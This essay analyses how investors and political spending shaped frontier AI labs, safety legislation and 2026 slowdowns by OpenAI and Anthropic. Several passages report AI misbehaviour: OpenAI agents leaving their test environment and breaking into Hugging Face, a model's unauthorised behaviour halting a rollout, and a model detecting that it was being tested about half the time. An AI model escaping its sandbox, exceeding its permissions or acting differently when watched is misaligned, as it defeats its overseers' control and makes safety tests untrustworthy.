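A new lab can draw talent from a leading one without immediately joining the race, as Thinking Machines did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started it in early 2025 and hired many of her old colleagues. Andreessen Horowitz led its $2 billion round that July. Its first product, Tinker, let customers adapt models that other companies had already published. In January 2026, OpenAI hired back two of the co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz.

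Reflection AI is the clearest attempt to add another lab to the race, since it wanted to compete with China's best open models. Periodic Labs hired senior researchers away from general-purpose AI to work on materials science. If anything, that should slow the two leading labs a little, though both could afford replacements.

The rounds in the table total about $7.3 billion, roughly 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026. In most of the formal models, adding labs increases the danger, but those models assume the labs can win. At the end of 2025, none of these four labs had the money to compete with OpenAI on computing power for long. They probably mattered more as other places for researchers to work, which also gave the leading labs a reason to pay their own staff more.

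Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia's funding of SSI also counts against the theory of common ownership. Both firms already owned part of OpenAI, and an owner trying to protect OpenAI's profits would have refused. The economist Leccese studied venture firms with competing investments and found that startups raised more money than others when their investor had already backed a rival. The company funded first was often worse off. Venture firms seem to want a share of whichever lab wins, and they will fund another lab to improve their chances.

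### Funding a careful competitor

Anthropic was also a spin-off. More than 20 venture firms turned it down at first, according to Anjney Midha, one of its investors. Much of its early money came instead from people connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and analysis to decide how to do the most good and have long worried about AI.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of research on human extinction, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round the next year.

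These two rounds supplied only about 0.5% of what Anthropic had raised by the middle of 2026. But a dollar invested after 20 refusals matters more than one in a round that investors are competing to join. Without its early backers, Anthropic might have started later, stayed small or never trained a large model, so they deserve an unusually large share of the credit or blame for what it became.

Supporters say that somebody was going to build frontier AI anyway, so it was better to have a careful lab among the leaders. Such a lab can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with authority. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Tallinn also hoped that his money would replace money from investors who cared less about safety.

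Critics say these funders added a third strong competitor to a race between OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also drew many safety-minded people away from OpenAI, which may have made OpenAI less careful. Tallinn himself had doubts, and said in 2023 that a lab focused on safety was welcome but that funding another lab was also a form of proliferation.

The critics have been right about one thing, that Anthropic did not stay a step behind the frontier, whatever its early funders intended. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. Moskovitz reportedly understood from Amodei that the company's releases would not push the frontier forward. But by 2026 Anthropic was raising money specifically to stay at the frontier, and it had dropped its promise to pause training.

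They also couldn't ensure that Anthropic's shareholders would keep caring about safety. When FTX collapsed amid fraud in 2022, it held roughly 8% of Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million. The estate had to repay FTX's creditors, so it could hardly choose buyers for their views on AI risk.

The rest of the dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but it would help to measure how long it took another lab to match each of Anthropic's advances. If rivals usually caught up in two months, removing Anthropic would have delayed the best available models by about two months, not counting any effect on how hard the rivals worked.

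That second effect is probably larger, and evidence of it would be in the rivals' records. Emails showing that OpenAI's managers shortened tests or brought forward a launch because of Claude would support the critics. But OpenAI's "code red" followed a release by Google, which would have been in the race anyway.

The supporters' best evidence would be a burdensome precaution that another lab adopted because Anthropic had, and kept when it became inconvenient. Similar policies are weak evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway, and OpenAI has since made its own more flexible. Testimony from the people who drafted those policies would be stronger evidence than the documents. So would an account from Anthropic's founders of what they would have done if Tallinn had also turned them down, because staying at OpenAI would have affected the race quite differently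 from joining Google.

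## Andreessen Horowitz's case for speed and its political spending

An investor can influence AI labs it has no stake in by campaigning on safety laws, which apply to every lab. Andreessen Horowitz has a small stake in OpenAI and is not known to have one in Anthropic, but it has campaigned for years on the rules both must follow. Its founders have explained at length why they want AI to develop as fast as possible.

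### The cost of delay

Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that human intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about and that AI can now add enormously to it. He expected a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster economic growth and new medicines. Four months later, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He considered it "a form of murder" to stop people from building an AI that could have prevented a death.

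Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for preventing the widespread use of civilian reactors. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Caution does harm some people, who are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them.

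Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value. On that estimate, investors would want too little speed, which reverses the argument that venture funds gain from speed while others bear the risk. In the earlier example of a careful plan and a fast plan, the lab is worth $10 billion to its owners if it succeeds, so its success would be worth $490 billion to everyone else. The fast plan raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, so outsiders gain an expected $49 billion from it and lose an expected $2 billion.

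But the calculation assumes that the world gets nothing if this one lab fails. With several labs at work, customers would probably get a similar model from a rival some months later, so the fast plan is worth only those months of benefits. The example also caps the harm at $100 billion, while Andreessen's opponents worry about far larger disasters.

The argument about lives has the same problem. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that the chance of extinction is practically zero.

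### Whether anyone can test the danger

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because animals evolved to fight for survival and AI did not. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asks the pessimists what their testable hypothesis is, what would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says they mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen, and he compares them to an apocalyptic cult.

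Those are fair questions, since a forecast that no evidence could count against is a poor basis for a law. The name-calling is less persuasive. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, doubts that AI will kill everyone but found no serious answer in the essay to the question of whether it will. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when describing its risks.

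Andreessen's statement that people control AI is also a prediction, and it has already been wrong at least once. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but the agents did not have to be alive to do something their owners had not intended, so the toaster comparison is not very reassuring.

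Andreessen accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already forbid nearly everything these groups might do, and using AI for defence. This approach could work against fraud but is less convincing for an engineered pandemic, because prosecuting the attackers afterwards would not save the victims and defenders might need time to prepare.

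Andreessen discussed the first essay at length with a mostly sympathetic interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Who gains from safety rules

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers got rich because the ban shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen compares people who fear extinction from AI to the Baptists and the chief executives of big AI companies to the bootleggers. He says these executives want the government to protect them from startups and free, open models.

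Marc Andreessen thinks the "bootleggers", who support regulation because they stand to profit from it, usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned this into a political programme. They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech", and that their firm would support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

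The economic logic is sound within limits, because a fixed cost hurts a small company more. If audits and paperwork cost every lab $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its latest annualized revenue. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models, would pay 1% of that sum every year.

However, the laws that the firm has fought hardest would cost most startups nothing, because they cover only developers of the most powerful models. The firm can answer that some startups hope to become frontier labs, and that many others build on open models, which developers worried about these laws might stop publishing.

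OpenAI's behaviour is harder for Andreessen Horowitz to explain, because if safety rules protect the leading labs, OpenAI should have welcomed them. But Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that both companies lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. Perhaps big companies oppose rules unless they can help write them. In October 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic had been offering Congress its own draft bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged it weaker than a similar bill already under discussion. Anthropic seems to have been trying to choose its own rules, but weak rules would do little to keep competitors out.

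Andreessen suspects that salaried safety researchers are paid to spread panic. Jacobs questions Andreessen's own motives in turn, since he grows richer whenever AI succeeds. Andreessen can't fairly object to that, though he is right that pointing to someone's motives doesn't refute their arguments.

Investors outside the firm took up the bootlegger argument in September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Altman largely agreed. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving because "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown would help the leaders. He also suspected that talk of dangerous AI was useful hype before a stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable.

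David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should simply slow down if their unreleased models were dangerous. Demanding their preferred regulations in return, he said, could amount to "blackmail of the public and the political system".

Burry's charge holds only if a slowdown also binds the followers, because competitors would catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down alone. His suspicion about hype fits Anthropic, which went public two months later, better than OpenAI, which had just postponed its listing. Sacks made the stronger point, because a lab that slows down without conditions makes a real sacrifice. Altman accepted part of it. According to ynet, he wrote that labs should not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, although he also supported uniform federal safety rules.

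### The argument from China

Andreessen believes the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and uses it to control populations, first at home and then abroad. He wants the United States to develop AI as hard and fast as it can. Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that if America fails to win in technology, it will also lose economically, militarily and culturally.

The argument works well in Washington. Andreessen told an interviewer that once China comes up, officials suddenly want American technology companies to succeed, according to Fortune (2023). Chinese reactions to the September proposals also gave the firm some support. Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War tactic for holding China back, so nobody could assume that Chinese labs would slow down too.

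The main objection is that being American does not make a lab's AI controllable. A race with China could push the leader to cut corners, just as a race between two American labs could. The United States can also stay ahead of China without dropping safety rules. One group that supports such rules ran advertisements praising a Republican senator for wanting to keep advanced chips out of China.

Andreessen's position on open models makes his case for speed harder to defend. He wants no regulatory barriers to them, even though Chinese companies can download them. He replies that AI is only mathematics and code, that the knowledge is already everywhere, and that stopping its spread would take a totalitarian world government. If he is right, it's hard to see how the United States could keep a decisive lead for long.

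### Two state bills

The firm's best claim to have stopped a safety law concerns California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

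Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, arguing that it would burden startups and discourage companies from publishing open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. The reason Newsom gave for vetoing it was nearly the opposite of the firm's. He said the bill covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

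Andreessen Horowitz plausibly contributed to the veto of SB 1047, but nobody can say whether the governor would have vetoed the bill without the firm's involvement. A governor does not have to give all his reasons, and any governor would hesitate to sign a bill that his state's richest industry opposes.

In New York, opponents weakened a bill but did not stop it. State assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which requires frontier labs to publish their safety protocols and disclose safety failures. His original text also required independent testing, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to reduce the reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen Horowitz helped found, supported the final version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies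 want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Industry lobbying is a likely reason for these cuts, though the firm was one of several lobbyists. Campaign money is a less likely reason, because the group spent most of its money against Bores after Hochul signed the law.

### Overriding the states

Congress could override state rules with a single federal law, which is called preemption. Companies would then follow one set of requirements instead of fifty. Critics object that Congress might cancel the states' rules without passing adequate ones of its own.

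The industry sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republicans tried again without success. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself cannot repeal them.

Andreessen Horowitz had better access to the White House than almost any other investor. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner, became a senior adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, its longtime managing partner, took charge of the federal government's personnel office. Sacks came from a different venture firm but held similar views. Andreessen had supported Trump in 2024 partly because of AI. President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires was another reason, according to a New York Times report cited on Kris Yotam's wiki.

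It is hard to tell how much this access changed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the Republican platform had already promised that. In 2026 his administration moved some way towards Andreessen Horowitz's opponents. Trump set up voluntary government testing of frontier models in June, and by October a White House task force was working on a system for reporting AI incidents. He still rejected a significant slowdown, arguing, as Andreessen had in 2023, that China might win.

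In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would require frontier labs to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far.

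The draft met resistance mostly for partisan reasons. Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were also sceptical. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had backed Obernolte in his primary. This suggests that the group could accept some federal rules if they replaced the states' rules, although it endorsed him before the draft came out.

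Illinois passed a law requiring audits of frontier labs only months after Leading the Future spent over $1 million on a congressional primary there. That spending evidently did not deter the state's legislators.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were its main backers when it started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to support politicians of either party who favoured light regulation and oppose those who didn't, and its positions would match Sacks's, according to Fortune (2025).

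Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the group $12.5 million in 2025, and another $25 million between them by April 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their contributions to the 2026 elections across all causes at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. For an investor who wants to influence frontier labs, political spending is much cheaper than buying shares, since $116 million would have bought about 0.01% of OpenAI at its March valuation.

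The main opposing group is Public First Action, which Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded in 2025. Its affiliated super PACs back candidates who want stronger safeguards. CNBC compared the two networks in the summer:

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by its own count | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
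| Spent by the end of June | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| Candidates' primary results by early July | 25 won, one lost, two still to vote | All won except Bores |

Leading the Future's fundraising lead may be smaller than it looks, because its January filings showed only $50.8 million. The rest was presumably pledges and money in affiliated groups that do not report to the Federal Election Commission.

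Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. Most journalists had assumed that the gift would pay for campaign advertisements. The second gift came with a similar restriction that also covered state and local elections.

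The restriction matters less than it seems to because US tax rules generally keep election work below half of such a nonprofit's spending. With $40 million going to public education, the group could spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to an affiliated super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

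Anthropic has commercial interests in regulation as well. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic, for its article *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that he would rather none of these groups existed but preferred to have some money on the side of regulation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress in Manhattan, to make an example of him. The attacks also made him famous. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published a day before the June primary, argued that they had increased his support. He narrowly lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

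The $8 million spent against Bores could easily have decided a close race. But the spending also brought him attention and donations, and Public First's affiliate spent money to help him, so the net effect is unclear. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating his defeat as a simple victory for the super PAC.

The effect on other politicians may matter more. A state legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill now knows that it could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, thinks the spending was meant to intimidate. If it worked, some bills were never introduced, and those are almost impossible to count.

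### The November results

Leading the Future's record in the primaries is less impressive than it looks. It spent over $1.2 million on two of its Texas candidates, who both had Trump's endorsement and won easily enough to avoid a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded in March that the group was taking credit for candidates who were sure to win, while Public First was spending in closer races.

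Leading the Future lost most of its riskier bets in the general election. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, despite $4.8 million of support from a super PAC closely linked to the network. Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana also lost after the network spent over $500,000 on each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

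Donations to the super PAC had already begun to fall. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, and the group reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but voters were not simply choosing between the two AI networks. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Hashim (2026) nevertheless thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). A voter can care about data centres and still choose a Democrat because of the economy. Public First's candidates benefited from the national swing, so their results don't prove that its spending worked.

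Leading the Future copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent about $200 million in 2024. Soon afterwards, the industry got a favourable law on stablecoins, a kind of digital money. That strategy suits an issue that most voters ignore, because politicians can please donors with little risk of losing votes. Most voters no longer ignore AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed innovation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026).

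So the spending failed to secure a federal override or a friendly Congress, and strong legislation is now more likely. It may still have bought some goodwill among the winners. The group's Democratic arm intervened in 15 Democratic primaries and endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so some of the Democrats who write the next AI bill will be indebted to it.

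### Where the firm and its labs disagree

Andreessen Horowitz's politics often differ from those of the frontier labs it has invested in, which suggests that it isn't only protecting its shares in them. In 2023 Altman recommended that the government license developers of powerful AI, as Guzman (2023) recalls in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Andreessen thought such a system would create a cartel. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after the firm had invested in his lab, xAI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

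The firm's many stakes in startups that use AI help to explain this. A free model that is good enough helps those startups but draws customers away from OpenAI. A licensing requirement that kept out new competitors to OpenAI could raise the value of the firm's OpenAI shares but hurt many of the other companies it has invested in.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI have agreed more on state laws, which both lobbied against, and Brockman gave heavily to the same super PAC as the firm. Even that alliance may be weakening. Brockman withdrew his $25 million in the same month that Altman publicly endorsed slower development, though published accounts do not connect the two decisions.

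## What happened when labs slowed down in 2026

By the time Altman endorsed slower development in September 2026, OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic had held back a finished model for months. More delays followed in the autumn. If investors and customers punish caution, these decisions should have done the labs noticeable harm, such as a lower valuation, a failed funding round or lost customers.

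| Event | What stopped | For how long | Cost, according to the lab | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Release of a finished model | February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion |
| OpenAI's August pause | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost" | No share price to watch |
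| Calls for pacing, September | Nothing at once | – | – | SoftBank fell 13.2%, and chip shares fell too |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Rollout of a new model | From 28 September | No figure | No share price to watch |
| Anthropic delays its next model | The first stage of training | At least six weeks | A "very substantial" delay | Shares rose 15.9% in a day |

Only the labs' suppliers and one of OpenAI's big shareholders clearly lost value. Whether that is the good news it looks like for anyone who wants labs to be careful depends on how much the labs actually gave up by slowing down.

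### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and called it too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog that is very sceptical of the labs, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Investors did not seem to mind when Anthropic withheld a model for being too powerful. Its $65 billion round in May valued the company at two and a half times its February valuation, and its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter. But investors also knew that Anthropic had a better model than the ones it was selling, so withholding it was fairly good advertising for the company.

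If Amodei is right about the lost lead, holding Mythos back may have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributed to its models falling behind OpenAI's. But Anthropic was also short of computing power by then, so it might not have been able to serve many more customers anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

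### OpenAI's two weeks in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. The company wanted time to strengthen its test environments after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

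OpenAI said that the new safeguards had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is only about three hours of revenue at OpenAI's latest reported pace, but the estimate doesn't include the cost of the pause.

The new monitoring could cost OpenAI more in the long run than a two-week pause because the expense recurs every year. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI promised not to bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it covered a tenth of the company's computing, the total computing bill would rise by 2%, which is affordable.

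Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*. OpenAI slowed down first, at least briefly, without a promise to do the same from its closest rival, Anthropic, which said that it did not need to slow down.

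OpenAI's pause was short. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers in early September (Fortune, 2026), although it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable, but notes that safety testers had told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. About half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested.

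OpenAI has no public share price, so investors' reaction is hard to measure. It has since reportedly sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, far above its valuation in March. That is only an asking price, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI expected investors to lower its valuation.

### The September calls and the fall in chip shares

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he wanted labs to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider deal that included authoritarian states. Altman agreed the same day.

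The next Monday, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13.2% in Tokyo. The memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell 5.3% and 3.7%, according to Ynet. Ynet also reported that the Philadelphia index of chip companies fell more than 4%, and that Micron, AMD and the computing providers CoreWeave and Nebius were down more than 6% at one point.

The fall in chip suppliers' share prices is the best evidence from 2026 that slowing down could cost investors money. If labs train fewer large models, they may order fewer chips, and investors had priced the suppliers' shares on the assumption of very fast growth. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, dismissed the drop as "noise". He still expected about $5 trillion of AI investment in the coming years, since running existing models for more customers also takes a huge amount of computing.

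The falls had other possible causes. Amodei had also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That warning could have frightened investors even if no one had slowed down. Altman had just ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares easily. The war with Iran had already unsettled markets.

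Some customers were also alarmed, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Startups that build on Claude or ChatGPT often plan their products around the next, better model. But their alarm did not necessarily mean lost sales, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. KTVU mentions no loss of customers or money, and a short halt would probably have caused little of either. Stopping a launch should still hurt a lab more than pausing training, because rivals can try to win over customers who are waiting for the product.

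### Would a listed OpenAI have less freedom?

When Altman postponed OpenAI's listing on safety grounds, he said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that anyone who thought money would keep OpenAI from stopping didn't understand the company.

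OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In June the New York Times had reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own listing. Altman therefore made his safety argument after the company had started to move the date.

He still has a point. A private company faces pressure from its investors mainly when it needs money. When a listed company makes an unpopular decision, its employees and customers can see the share price fall within minutes, and many more shareholders can afford to sue.

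Investors can have more power over a private lab than over a listed one when it needs to raise money, because they can refuse to supply the next $50 billion. Shareholders who dislike a listed company's decision can sell to somebody else, but the company keeps the cash it has already raised. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, so staying private gives it much freedom only while it has plenty of cash or new investors who will accept delays.

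Anthropic was a useful comparison because it continued with its listing after calling for slower development. It announced a delay eleven days after its shares began trading.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. He wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values, and to make its weights, the numbers it learns, harder to steal. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

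Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and Amodei expected this to make up part of the loss, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

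Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If those people stay in their new jobs, this may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

Even so, Anthropic was progressing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks from a year would leave 46 weeks, enough for about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

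Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, up $14.57 to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. That added nearly $200 billion to the value of its outstanding shares. Taken at face value, the rise means investors welcomed the delay.

### Why the share price settles little

Economists test such claims with an event study, which estimates how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. They first use past prices, usually from several months, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. They then subtract the movement they would have expected on the day of the news from the actual movement. The remainder, called the "abnormal return", is meaningful only if it is large compared with the share's usual unexplained movements.

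If the market rose 1% on 30 November and Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the market, the expected gain is 2% and the abnormal return is 13.9%. For a company whose unexplained daily movements are typically about 2%, that would be seven times the usual size and almost certainly not due to chance. If the typical movement is 10%, chance alone would produce a rise or fall of at least 13.9% about one day in six.

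Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, so nobody could estimate the stock's normal behaviour with any confidence, but it was clearly volatile. The price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and closed at $91.88 on 27 November, a rise of 24% in less than two trading days, before Amodei had announced anything.

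The next problem is that index funds had to buy the shares on the day of the announcement. Anthropic was joining several MSCI indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and funds that track an index must own the companies in it. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) reported that the investment bank Berenberg had estimated that such funds, across all the main indexes, might buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month.

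The timing fits index buying fairly well. News of the essay came out shortly before the market opened, and the shares began the day up about 7%. They were up 11.4% just after one o'clock, according to the Russian magazine Profile, and 15.9% at the close. If investors reacted to the news immediately, it accounted for less than half of the day's rise. But they may have needed a few hours to digest a long essay, so the essay could have caused the later gains too.

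A researcher also cannot simply subtract the effect of joining the index. MSCI had confirmed the date more than a week earlier, which gave traders time to buy in advance. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The most awkward problem for an event study is that the delay was already partly public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October, said the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. An event study can measure only the effect of what investors didn't know, and anyone who had read the prospectus learned on 30 November only that the delay was a bit longer and would run into January.

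Shareholders might also have liked Amodei's call in the essay for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. A company with over $100 billion of new money can afford government testing more easily than a small one. Investors may also have bought the shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown.

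So the rise is weak evidence of how the delay affected confidence. A large, immediate loss of confidence seems unlikely, but index buying could have hidden a small one.

The listing is arguably better evidence. Anthropic told investors about the delay and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and they then paid more than it had first asked. Nobody knows what they would have paid without the delay, but the sale still set a record.

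### Two or three days

The six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his race model. Lifland (2026), who gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

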